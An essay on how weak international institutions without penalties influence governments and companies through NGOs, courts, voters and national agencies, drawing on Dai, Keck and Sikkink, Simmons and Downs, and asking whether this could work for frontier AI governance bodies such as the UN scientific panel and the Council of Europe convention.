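# How NGOs, courts, employees and national agencies carry the influence of weak international institutions, and whether this could work for frontier AI

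## What a weak international institution is, and which ones deal with frontier AI

International institutions are the organisations, treaties and regular meetings through which governments, and sometimes companies, handle matters that cross borders. A few can punish a member that breaks the rules. The UN Security Council can order an arms embargo, and the International Monetary Fund can withhold the next instalment of a loan. Most have no such power. Their members meet regularly, adopt texts and publish findings, but the institution cannot penalise a government that ignores them. Governments and companies still sometimes change course because of these institutions. One explanation is that campaigners, judges, voters, employees or officials take up the rules and findings and use them at home to hold governments and companies to account.

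Whether that explanation holds matters a good deal for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have set up a fair number of international arrangements on AI since 2023, and none of the main ones carries a penalty. (The European Union's AI Act does carry fines, but it applies directly as law inside the EU and so belongs with domestic law.)

### Rules, information and a forum

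A weak international institution is an international body, agreement or pledge that cannot itself impose material penalties or withhold material benefits. "Weak" refers only to these powers, and a weak institution may still be influential. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN-backed body that reviews climate science, cannot fine anybody, but climate negotiators work from its reports. An institution is still weak if a national court fines a company for breaking a standard that originated in the institution's text, because the court imposes the penalty.

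*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, treats a wide range of bodies as international institutions, including formal organisations such as the World Health Organization, small secretariats that administer treaties, and informal groups of states such as the G7. Pledges that companies make at a governmental summit stretch the term further, but here too no higher authority can make the parties keep their promises.

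An intermediary is anyone who uses an international rule or finding to press or help a government or company to change. It may be an NGO, a court, an employee, an agency, a legislator or an investor. The definition includes helping because many intermediaries are on the government's side. For example, an official who has wanted to regulate something for years may finally get a meeting with the minister because of an international text.

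A weak institution can give NGOs, courts, employees and national agencies a rule to cite, information they did not have, or a forum where someone has to answer them. Two of the seven institutional models in *International AI Institutions* provide most of this. Bodies that build scientific consensus supply information, and bodies that build political consensus supply a forum and often a rule. The rule is usually soft law, an informal standard that states may adopt but that no one can enforce the way a court enforces a statute. A body that enforces restrictions, or that provides benefits it can withdraw, does not count as weak under the definition used here.

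To see how a weak institution can have influence, suppose a group of countries signs an agreement on clean bathing water. The agreement sets a limit on bacteria but no penalties for exceeding it. A small secretariat publishes readings from every beach, and environment ministers meet once a year. In one seaside town, a water company lets sewage into the bay.

The rule affects the company through a swimmers' club, whose lawyer argues before a local judge that "clean" in the national water act should mean the limit the government signed. The information reaches the town hall through a hotel owner, who sees from the published readings that the next town's beach is cleaner and knows that her guests can see this too. At the forum, the minister has to tell her foreign counterparts when the bay will be clean, and the following spring an opposition member of parliament reads the date back to her.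 The secretariat takes no action against the company or the town itself. Any of these routes can fail. The judge may decide that the agreement has no bearing on the water act, the hotel owner may prefer that nobody publish the readings, and the minister may send a deputy who promises nothing.

### Compliance, effect and selection

Suppose that five years later, 90 percent of beaches in member countries meet the limit, compared with 60 percent in countries that never joined. Is the agreement working?

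Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, whatever the reason for it, and here it stands at 90 percent. The effect is something else: the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the institution. Perhaps the member countries were already building sewage works and would have reached 85 percent with no agreement. Then the effect is 5 points. The remaining 25 points of the gap come from selection, the tendency of states and companies to join agreements they would have kept anyway. In symbols, let Y₁ be the outcome with the agreement and Y₀ the outcome without it, each averaged over a group of countries:

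Y₁(members) − Y₀(non-members) = [Y₁(members) − Y₀(members)] + [Y₀(members) − Y₀(non-members)]

or, with the numbers above, 90 − 60 = (90 − 85) + (85 − 60). The first bracket is the effect on members and the second is selection.

Researchers can measure the 90 and the 60, but they have to estimate the 85, because nobody can observe what the members would have done had they not joined. Most of the dispute over weak institutions is about how to make that estimate. The calculation also assumes that the agreement did not affect non-members. If some of them quietly copied the limit, the 60 is higher than it would have been without the agreement, and comparing members with non-members misses part of what the agreement achieved.

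Compliance can therefore be high even when an agreement has almost no effect, for example when the limit is so lax that every country met it before signing. An agreement can also have a large effect on a country that doesn't comply. If it raises the country's share of clean beaches from 20 percent to 55, the country is still in breach at nearly half its beaches, but it has changed far more than a neighbour whose beaches were already clean. Selection can also hide an agreement's effect. If countries with dirty beaches join in the hope of technical help, members will look worse than non-members even though the agreement is working. The effect can also be negative, if outside criticism makes a government more determined to resist.

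The same scheme applies to companies. An AI developer that pledges to publish a safety policy, and already has an unpublished one, can comply fully and immediately. The pledge did not cause the company to write the policy, but it may affect whether the public can read it or whether the company feels free to withdraw it later.

The evidence on AI is mostly about who signed each framework, and signatures don't show whether it has any effect. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), a news agency's account of the first report by a new UN scientific panel, more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist worldwide, and people rarely test whether they work.

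### The UN's panel and its dialogue

That panel is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all five UN regions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist, co-chair it. It published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in what AI can do. The members also describe a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear.

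The Panel provides information but does not regulate or recommend policies. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) describes its role as scientific, not regulatory. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This follows the climate panel's practice. Anyone who wants to use the findings against a government can therefore quote the Panel on, for example, how fast capabilities are growing, but has to make their own argument for what the government should do about it.

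Some of the findings are specific enough to quote in a parliament. Tanner and colleagues highlight the estimate that the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. They also highlight the finding that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The Panel plans to publish shorter briefs before its next annual report, including one on how effective governance instruments are. That brief could address the figure missing from the beach example, but only if someone has done the relevant studies.

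The UN Panel's weak point is access to data, because it has no power to demand anything from a developer. Climate scientists can launch weather balloons without asking oil companies, but critics cited in *International AI Institutions* expected a panel on digital technology to have a much harder time gathering evidence, because companies restrict the data that researchers would need.

The General Assembly paired the Panel with a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, explains that the Panel is meant to build the evidence and the Dialogue to turn it into direction for policymakers. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states had a seat, and companies, civil society groups and academics also took part. Tanner and colleagues call the Dialogue the first international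 AI forum of that breadth.

Six months of UN consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Many organisations therefore care enough about safety that they might carry safety norms to governments, but many governments are far from sharing their priorities. The respondents chose to take part, so their ranking is weak evidence of what voters think.

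In a UN News interview that allAfrica carried before the meeting, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, said that frontier AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. So most of the delegations in Geneva came from countries with no frontier developer of their own to regulate. The United States took part at working level, and its representative, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke in favor of adoption and economic growth.

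The Panel has a three-year remit, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN will have a new Secretary-General by then. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that António Guterres used the Geneva meeting to announce four measures: a child-safety pledge, a network and a fund to help countries build AI capacity, and an initiative on environmental transparency. His successor will be responsible for carrying them out. Judging by their titles, none of the four deals with dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

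### The International AI Safety Report

An older source of information, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks. Bengio chairs this report too, and independent experts write it. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international organisations comments on the drafts. Like the UN Panel, the report makes no policy recommendations.

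Participants in the expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the two reports converging on a shared set of issues, including labour-market disruption, biosecurity, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Both groups of writers also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risk before release. Because the two panels have the same chair, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent panels would be. Still, legislators can now cite either a report focused narrowly on risk or one that carries the UN's name. *International AI Institutions* also lists a danger, that a body asked to state a scientific consensus where none exists may produce a public quarrel instead.

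### The Council of Europe convention

Only one of the main instruments, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is meant to be legally binding on states. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026.

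The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in a copy of 23 October 2026, lists no other ratification and no date of entry into force. Even if four more countries had ratified that day, the three-month waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 February 2027. The United States and the United Kingdom have signed but not ratified the convention, and China has not signed it.

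If the convention gets the ratifications it needs, states would owe duties to one another over AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention applies in full to systems that public authorities use. For private companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures"; Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. National defence is outside the convention's scope, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly excluded too, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights. The research exclusion covers much of what worries people about frontier AI, because a developer may train and test a model for months before anyone else sees it. The parties would still have to exchange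 relevant information on risks found in research.

International supervision would be light. Each state reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and hold public hearings, and states settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Domestic institutions would do more of the supervising. Article 26 requires every party to set up or name at least one independent body to oversee compliance, and to give it the powers, expertise and money it needs. The treaty therefore provides for a domestic intermediary in each state. If a state failed to fund that body, the Conference could object, but no more powerful body would.

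The EU's ratification also shows how hard it is to tell whether a treaty changes its parties' behaviour or whether they join because they already comply. The EU has declared that it will carry out its duties over private companies through its AI Act, which dates from 13 June 2024, almost three months before the convention opened for signature. On this point, then, the EU can comply by following a law it already had. The convention might still have shaped the Act, since officials negotiated the two texts over the same years, and it might make the Act harder to repeal. But it did not stop the EU from postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months in the summer after it ratified, as Tanner and colleagues note.

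### The institutions side by side

The remaining arrangements depend on companies acting voluntarily or on agencies cooperating. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, frontier developers promised to publish policies for handling severe risks. The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the G7 started and the OECD runs, collects companies' own accounts of how they manage risk. National AI institutes compare testing methods in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The full set of arrangements as of mid-November 2026 is shown below.

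| Institution | Members | Output | Access to companies | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Annual report (first in July 2026) and short briefs; no policy recommendations | No right to data or models | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 193 states | Meetings: Geneva, July 2026; New York, May 2027 | Companies attend and send in comments | None |
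| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts; advisers from about 30 countries and several organisations | Recurring review of evidence; no policy recommendations | No right to data or models | None |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, 1 ratification; not in force | Binding duties for states, once in force; national reports | Only through each state's own measures | None; states negotiate |
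| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at the launch, more later | Companies' published safety policies | Companies sign directly and decide what to publish | None |
| G7/OECD Hiroshima reporting framework | Open to any developer that volunteers | Companies' published answers to a common questionnaire | Self-reporting | None |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at the launch | Shared testing methods and joint exercises | Through agreements between a national institute and a company | None |

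The column on access needs careful reading because "access" covers quite different things. Company executives now regularly attend international meetings. The G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies at Évian in June 2026, and a new AI for Good Global Commission includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Google, Anthropic and other companies. Its stated priority is internet access for the 2.2 billion people still offline. In October the Council of Europe (2026) announced a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI. These arrangements give officials a chance to talk to companies, but they do not let anyone check what a company says about a model.

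National agencies have the closest thing to that kind of access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements with the last three, announced in May 2026, provide for evaluation before release. The companies made these agreements voluntarily with one government, so the network as a body has no claim on the results.

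China is building a separate institution. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose declared purpose is to provide a platform for cooperation on innovation.

None of the institutions in the table can make a developer hand over a model, a test result or an incident log. They also can't inspect a data centre, stop a training run, delay a release, fine a company or cut off its supply of chips, or make a state do any of these things for them. Such powers exist only in domestic law, if at all, and coverage is uneven in the jurisdictions that matter most. The EU can fine companies under the AI Act. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a framework under which developers may give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but it expressly rules out any mandatory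 licence or clearance.

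## The case that domestic groups can do the enforcing

Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, explains in two articles and a book how people inside a country can enforce an agreement when the institution behind it cannot. Dai (2007), in *International Institutions and National Policies*, argues that even weak institutions may have powerful effects on states in this way. Other scholars, writing mostly about human rights, have described how groups with no influence at home find it abroad, and how people can use a treaty once their government has ratified it.

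### Winners and losers at home

From the mid-1980s, most scholars of international institutions thought of compliance as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each government does best if it cheats while the others keep an agreement, but all are worse off if everyone cheats than if everyone complies. Governments that deal with each other repeatedly can avoid this outcome, because a cheat can expect the others to retaliate or stop trusting it. On this view, an institution helps by letting every member know who has cheated.

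Dai (2007) points to a gap in this account in *Compliance mechanisms*, a chapter of the same book. Even when an institution publishes who has complied, other states often don't use the information to reward or punish. Members of the same agreement also comply to very different degrees, which is hard to explain with a theory that treats each country as a single player. Dai argues that what looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma between countries can look entirely different inside one of them, where some people gain from a breach and others lose.

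In the seaside town from the bathing-water example, the hotel owner and the swimmers lose when sewage goes into the bay. The water company gains because it doesn't have to build a treatment plant, and so do the customers who would have paid for it. Trade agreements also create winners and losers. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict subsidies to particular firms and industries. Rickard (2010) notes in *Democratic differences* that when a government obeys these rules, consumers benefit and the firms that wanted the subsidies lose.

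Dai (2005), in *Why Comply?*, turns this into a game-theoretic model. The players are a government, which decides whether to comply, and its domestic constituencies, the groups inside the country that gain or lose from compliance and can reward or punish the government. These groups differ in their electoral leverage, which is how much their votes or support matter to the government's survival, and in how much they know about what the government has done. In the model, the government's choice depends on both their leverage and their information. It can comply without believing in the agreement or being threatened by a foreign state.

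Some arithmetic makes the logic easier to see. It is an illustration and not Dai's own model, which is more general. Suppose a government has to decide whether to build the treatment plant that the bathing-water agreement requires. People who want the plant hold 30 percent of the decisive votes, the ones that could go either way and settle the next election. People who don't want it hold 15 percent. Everyone has the same amount at stake, but only those who can tell whether the government complied will vote on the matter. Opponents would see the cost on their water bills, so 90 percent of them can tell. Bacteria are invisible, and only 20 percent of supporters can tell. Each side's weight is its share of the votes multiplied by the share of its members who can tell:

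Supporters: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

Opponents: 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135

The plant would win the government 6 percent of the decisive votes and lose it 13.5 percent. So the government breaks the agreement, although supporters outnumber opponents two to one. Then the secretariat starts publishing readings from every beach, the local papers print them, and the share of supporters who can tell rises to 60 percent:

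Supporters: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

Now the government builds the plant, although nobody has changed their mind about sewage or gained a vote. The tipping point is when the readings reach 45 percent of supporters (0.135 ÷ 0.30 = 0.45). At 40 percent, they would have made no difference to the decision.

By the same calculation, monitoring is useless if supporters have too few votes or opponents have too much at stake. If supporters held 10 percent of the decisive votes, their weight could never exceed 0.10, even if all of them read the figures. If each opponent had twice as much at stake as each supporter, the opponents' weight would double to 0.27 and they would win again. Published readings also inform opponents, but this hardly matters in the original example because most opponents are already informed. Informing the rest would raise their weight only to 0.15.

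Neither real governments nor researchers can look up these percentages, but the reasoning still suggests that a weak institution can influence a government by informing people who already have leverage and want compliance. It may need to do very little else. Dai illustrates the argument with the European agreements on acid rain, where countries complied to different degrees.

A group's leverage depends on the electoral system as well as the group's size. In an example Rickard borrows, an industry with 100 employees makes up 10 percent of the electorate in a district of 1,000 voters, which gives a candidate good reason to listen to it, but only 0.1 percent in a district of 100,000. Under proportional representation, where parties collect votes from across the country, no single district matters so much, and parties have more reason to court large groups such as consumers. Rickard studied democracies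 that belonged to the world trade system between 1980 and 2003 and found that governments elected under majoritarian rules were more likely to break the system's limits on narrow subsidies and protection than those elected under proportional rules.

One such case began in March 2002, when the United States imposed tariffs of 30 percent on imported steel. The WTO ruled them illegal in November 2003. Rickard explains the tariffs as a bid for votes in steel-producing states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania shortly before the midterm elections. The voters who mattered most wanted the breach, which fits Dai's argument well. It also means that elections don't automatically favour compliance, though earlier writers on democracy and treaties tended to assume they did.

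### Who notices a breach

In the bathing-water example the secretariat takes the readings itself, but few treaty bodies have the staff or authority to do that. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, draws on research on the US Congress to explain who finds breaches when the institution doesn't. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress supervises government agencies mainly by making it easy for citizens and interest groups to complain when an agency harms them. It then responds to the complaints, as a fire brigade responds to alarms, and relies less on sending out patrols to look for wrongdoing. In fire-alarm monitoring of a treaty, affected or interested outsiders detect and report breaches, rather than the institution carrying out inspections itself.

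Dai admits that the comparison is imperfect, because Congress creates the agencies and delegates power to them, while states create the international institutions that are supposed to watch them. But she adds that even Congress rarely relies on direct sanctions.

States design a treaty's monitoring and want to spend no more on it than they must, so Dai looks at what they gain from it. That depends on who the victims of a breach are and whether their own governments want to protect them. When a state secretly arms itself, the victims are other states, which will certainly protect themselves. When a government tortures prisoners, the victims are its own citizens, and that government has the least interest in revealing the facts. When the victims are people or firms in another country, their government may help them, unless helping would hurt a domestic interest it cares about more.

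It also matters whether the victims can easily detect a breach, which means noticing the harm and knowing who caused it. A prisoner beaten by guards can do both. Fishing crews see that their nets are empty but can't tell which country's trawlers took too much, and nobody can feel the ozone layer getting thinner. The victims' position and their government's attitude combine to give four arrangements.

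| Victims' governments want to protect them | Victims can detect breaches cheaply | Main monitors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The treaty organisation | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Yes | Yes | Victims and their governments | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade |
| No | Yes | Victims and NGOs | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights |
| Only partly | No | NGOs | International whaling convention |

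A secret nuclear weapons programme threatens other states, but they can't see it until somebody tests a bomb, so they pay the International Atomic Energy Agency to look for such programmes. According to Dai, its inspectors visit the sites under safeguards every six months, compare the records with the nuclear material they find, and can make a special inspection if they suspect a breach.

Trade doesn't need such an inspectorate, because an exporter quickly finds out when a foreign government has shut it out, and knows which government did it. The firm complains to its own government, which can bring a formal case under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) or, since 1995, in the WTO. The trade body also reviews its members' policies, but Dai finds that these reviews do little to expose breaches. Many grievances never become cases, especially if the firm is poor or can't get a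 minister's attention.

Victims of human rights abuses can easily establish what happened, but it is hard to get that information out of the country. Treaty bodies mostly collect reports that governments write about themselves. In 1992 the UN Secretary-General found that nearly all of the 164 states in the main human rights treaties had at least one overdue report. NGOs supply the missing information. The UN Human Rights Committee found Japan's first report, submitted in 1980, vague. Before Japan submitted its second in 1987, twelve Japanese NGOs obtained copies and published counter-reports.

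Governments are not eager to enforce environmental treaties, because each wants its neighbours to stop polluting but would also like to spare its own industry the expense. Victims are poorly placed to enforce them, because they often can't trace the damage to its source. Organisations that choose to pay for monitoring therefore do much of it. Greenpeace gave the International Whaling Commission detailed evidence about an illegal factory ship from Chile and about Spanish catches above quota. It also exposed a private Japanese trade in whale products with Taiwan, and the Taiwanese industry shut down as a result.

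Most weak institutions fall in the last two rows of the table because governments that don't want anyone to find breaches don't fund inspectors. The institution stays weak, and outsiders are left to find the breaches. Dai argues that people who want an environmental treaty to copy nuclear inspections are asking governments to pay for something most of them have little interest in. It may be more realistic to help the outsiders, for example by giving them a regular way to submit what they know. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), representatives of workers and employers sit with governments on the committee that deals with national reports. The ILO has received over 80 percent of the reports due in every year outside the Second World War, and Dai credits the presence of people who can contradict the government. The comparison with other treaty bodies is loose, since the ILO differs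 from them in many other ways.

Outsiders have reasons to keep quiet, too. Somebody who reports abuse may suffer more of it. A firm that pays lawyers to document an illegal trade barrier helps its competitors as much as itself. Dai thinks these problems limit monitoring without preventing it. A few firms can be enough to persuade a government to act, some victims report abuse because they hope for redress, and NGOs gain members and money from publicity.

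But an organisation that depends on publicity will also choose its cases for publicity. Dai mentions a photograph Greenpeace circulated of a Soviet whaler firing a harpoon over one of the group's inflatable boats. It was an effective campaign image, but it didn't show how many whales the other fleets were taking. Treaty organisations have to cover all their members if they want to look impartial, while NGOs can pick a few suspects. An NGO's evidence can therefore be accurate about one country but omit another that is equally guilty.

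The 2002 theory explains who monitors, but Dai does not claim that monitoring alone changes behaviour. The people who find a breach may be unable to stop it. They still need leverage over the government, or help from someone who has it.

There is good evidence that NGO monitoring can work without elections. *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in China, where citizens don't elect city governments. The central government had ordered cities to disclose information about how they managed pollution. The researchers randomly chose which cities an NGO would publicly rate, and the ratings made city governments more likely to comply. But Chinese cities answer to a central government that can act on such ratings, and national governments have no comparable authority above them.

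### Pressure from abroad

Groups with neither votes nor access to anyone in power can still bring pressure on their government from abroad. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). When a government refuses to listen to a group of its own citizens, the group sends its evidence to allies in other countries. Those allies take it to their own governments or to an international organisation, and these press the first government.

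Keck and Sikkink sort activists' tactics into four kinds. Activists move credible information quickly to where it will have the most effect. They use symbols and stories to make a distant situation understandable. They seek leverage by recruiting a powerful ally that can threaten to withhold money or trade, or to embarrass the government. They also use "accountability politics", finding a promise the government has already made and showing how far its conduct falls short. Weak institutions are most useful for this last tactic, because governments make many promises through them.

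One of the best-known cases is the Soviet Union, which in 1975 signed the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding agreement between European and North American states that included respect for human rights. Soviet citizens could not vote their government out, but the agreement led to review conferences, and a handful of dissidents in Moscow formed a group to collect evidence for them. According to Dai, the Moscow Helsinki Group prepared 26 documents for the 1977 conference in Belgrade and 138 for the 1980 conference in Madrid. Western delegations could then confront Soviet diplomats with cases and names. The Soviet authorities responded by arresting many of the group's members, and it had to disband in 1982.

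Dai's article gives other examples that follow much the same course. In 1987 two Nigerian lawyers founded the Civil Liberties Organization to help prisoners held for long periods without charge or trial. Its staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons, and the lawyers published a report. The press covered the report, and international human rights groups joined the cause and brought it to international bodies. Dai also cites Sikkink's earlier research on Mexico, where abuses escaped foreign scrutiny for a long time, until NGOs inside and outside the country began to document them together.

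In Dai's electoral model, the group that wants compliance has some influence over its own government. In the boomerang it has almost none, and a foreign government may apply the pressure by suspending aid or blocking a loan. This is ordinary coercion by a state, even if the international institution has no means of coercion itself. A successful boomerang therefore isn't always evidence that domestic groups can do the enforcing. Sometimes they only provide the information a stronger state acts on, and the method is then of little use against a state that others can't pressure without doing too much harm to themselves.

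### What people do with a ratified treaty

*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) examines what happens in domestic politics after a government ratifies a treaty. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, thinks that other states seldom care enough about a country's human rights to enforce them from outside, and that the people who live there have the strongest interest in doing so. She describes three ways a treaty can help them.

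One route is through the national agenda. Governments have limited time, and many would never get round to a subject like the legal age of marriage on their own. A finished treaty puts it in front of them. Ministries have to compare the text with existing law, and the legislature may have to debate ratification. This route works mainly by giving politicians and officials who were already sympathetic an occasion to act, so it doesn't need a mass movement.

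Domestic groups can also go to court. Once a treaty is part of national law, or judges accept it as a guide to interpreting national law, a lawyer can ask a court to apply it. The government then has to answer an argument about its own commitments in open court. Even if the plaintiff loses, the case can bring press coverage to the issue. Litigation depends on courts independent enough to rule against the government and on officials who obey the ruling.

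The third route, mobilisation, is the most ambitious part of the theory. Simmons reasons that people will organise to demand a right when the expected value is high enough, which depends on how much they value the right and how likely they think they are to get it. A treaty can raise both. People may come to see as a right something they had regarded as bad luck. They can also point out that the government has accepted the principle, so they are harder to dismiss as extremists. Lawyers and foreign organisations may join them, which improves their chances.

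Simmons therefore predicts that treaties matter most in countries that are moving towards democracy or have only part of it. The expected value of a claim should be highest there, because people have both the motive and the means to bring one. In a stable democracy, people have a good chance of winning but little to gain, since they already enjoy most of the rights in the treaty. Those living under a settled dictatorship have a great deal to gain and almost no chance of winning. Simmons tests this prediction with statistics on several human rights treaties.

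All three routes depend on a treaty that a state can ratify. Scientific reports and voluntary pledges can put a subject on the agenda, and campaigners can quote them, but they give a judge much less to apply than a treaty does. Of the AI arrangements described earlier, only the Council of Europe convention could support all three routes, and it is not yet in force.

### The conditions

People who hold this view would expect domestic enforcement to fail if nobody in the country minded the breach. The people affected have to see the breach as harmful and connect the harm with the rule. Keck and Sikkink found that transnational campaigns did best against bodily harm to vulnerable people, where a short and clear chain of causes led to somebody responsible, and against denial of legal equality of opportunity. A harm spread thinly over millions of people, or one that may come only in twenty years,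 is far harder to campaign on.

The rule has to be precise enough for a layperson, or at least a journalist with a few hours to look into it, to recognise a breach. A bacteria limit is clearly precise enough, but a duty to take "appropriate measures" is not, because the government can always reply that its measures were appropriate, and better information about them won't settle the argument.

People also need enough freedom to pass on what they know. Dai expects domestic groups in the most repressive countries to rely on foreign NGOs to publicize their evidence, while citizens of freer countries can use formal procedures, such as individual petitions to the European Court of Human Rights. Even so, an insider must first take the risk of speaking to someone they don't know.

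A group with no leverage of its own needs a target that is vulnerable to pressure from somebody else. Keck and Sikkink count governments as vulnerable if they want aid, trade, or a good reputation among states they regard as peers. A government that wants none of these can ignore a boomerang campaign for years.

Finally, the supporters of compliance have to outweigh its opponents, and Dai's model has no built-in bias towards compliance. Opponents are often firms that know exactly what a rule would cost them and pay people to make that known, while supporters may hardly know that they are a group. A weak institution can partly close this information gap, but it has much less power over how many votes each side has.

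## The case that agreements without sanctions change little

Governments write the agreements they sign, and they know roughly who will hold them to account. They can limit their promises to what they already planned to do, draft an agreement mainly with the next election in mind, or make pledges from which voters learn nothing. Sceptics think this explains why so many weak agreements exist and why domestic groups may gain little from them.

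### Easy promises

In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Ronald Mitchell and other scholars reported that states mostly keep their agreements and that punishment has very little to do with it. In their view, a state that breaks a rule has usually misread an ambiguous text, run short of money or staff, or suffered an economic shock, and it needs help more than punishment. If they are right, a weak institution hardly needs domestic or foreign enforcers.

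Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that this may be because agreements require little. They imagine a school board member who has cut the music budget and counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make very few, although hers now rehearse 75 percent less, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose what to agree to, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

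The depth of cooperation, which corresponds to musical difficulty, is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a treaty requires every member to cut pollution by 10 percent and they were going to cut it by 9 percent anyway, its depth is one percentage point. Unlike effect, depth doesn't depend on whether states comply, but it is just as hard to estimate.

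Deep agreements are harder to keep because the temptation to cheat usually grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Suppose two countries share a bay, and the current carries each one's sewage to the other's beaches. Under a shallow agreement, each spends 1 a year on treatment and gets cleaner water worth 3, for a net gain of 2. Under a deep agreement, each spends 10 and gets cleaner water worth 14, for a net gain of 4. The gain from cooperating doubles, but the amount a country saves by skipping treatment rises tenfold, from 1 to 10.

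A government that secretly stops treating its sewage for a year saves 1 under the shallow agreement and 10 under the deep one. If the neighbour finds out and stops too, the cheat loses 2 for each year of retaliation under the shallow agreement and 4 under the deep one. One year of retaliation is therefore enough to leave a government worse off for cheating on the shallow agreement. Under the deep agreement, the cheat would lose only 8 in two years, so the neighbour has to retaliate for three. Protecting the deep agreement, which is worth twice as much to both countries, therefore requires retaliation that lasts three times as long.

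Now suppose nobody retaliates, and a country that cheats loses only 1.5, from embarrassment at the next ministers' meeting. That loss is enough to deter cheating on the shallow agreement but far too small to deter it on the deep one. If countries anticipate this, they will sign only the shallow agreement and comply with it, and an observer could easily conclude that embarrassment works very well.

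Downs and colleagues make the same calculation for two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. A threat to retaliate for two periods can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but deeper cuts always need more punishment if the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

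They find the pattern in several real agreements. SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, by contrast, governments agreed on much deeper liberalisation in the early 1990s and also made it nearly automatic for the new World Trade Organization to authorise retaliation. Its predecessor had authorised retaliation only once.

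Their case of oil tankers is the most instructive on domestic enforcement. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ranged from three to more than thirty times the limit. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which officials can see, and ships without the right certificate risked detention in port at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner installed the tanks. Owners changed their behaviour only when they faced a real penalty, but port authorities imposed it without needing an international body to do so.

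The treaties that cut nuclear missiles and conventional forces in Europe at the end of the Cold War fit this argument less well, because they were deep but had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was falling apart, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but it also shows how easily a critic can reclassify a deep agreement as a shallow one after the fact. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but they complain that policymakers don't know how to bring such changes about on purpose.

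The two sides are closer than they look, because Downs and colleagues count domestic law as enforcement and suspect that the most effective schemes are decentralised. By their definition, a government that loses an election because it broke an agreement has been penalised. The two sides disagree over whether domestic groups can impose a penalty large enough for a deep agreement.

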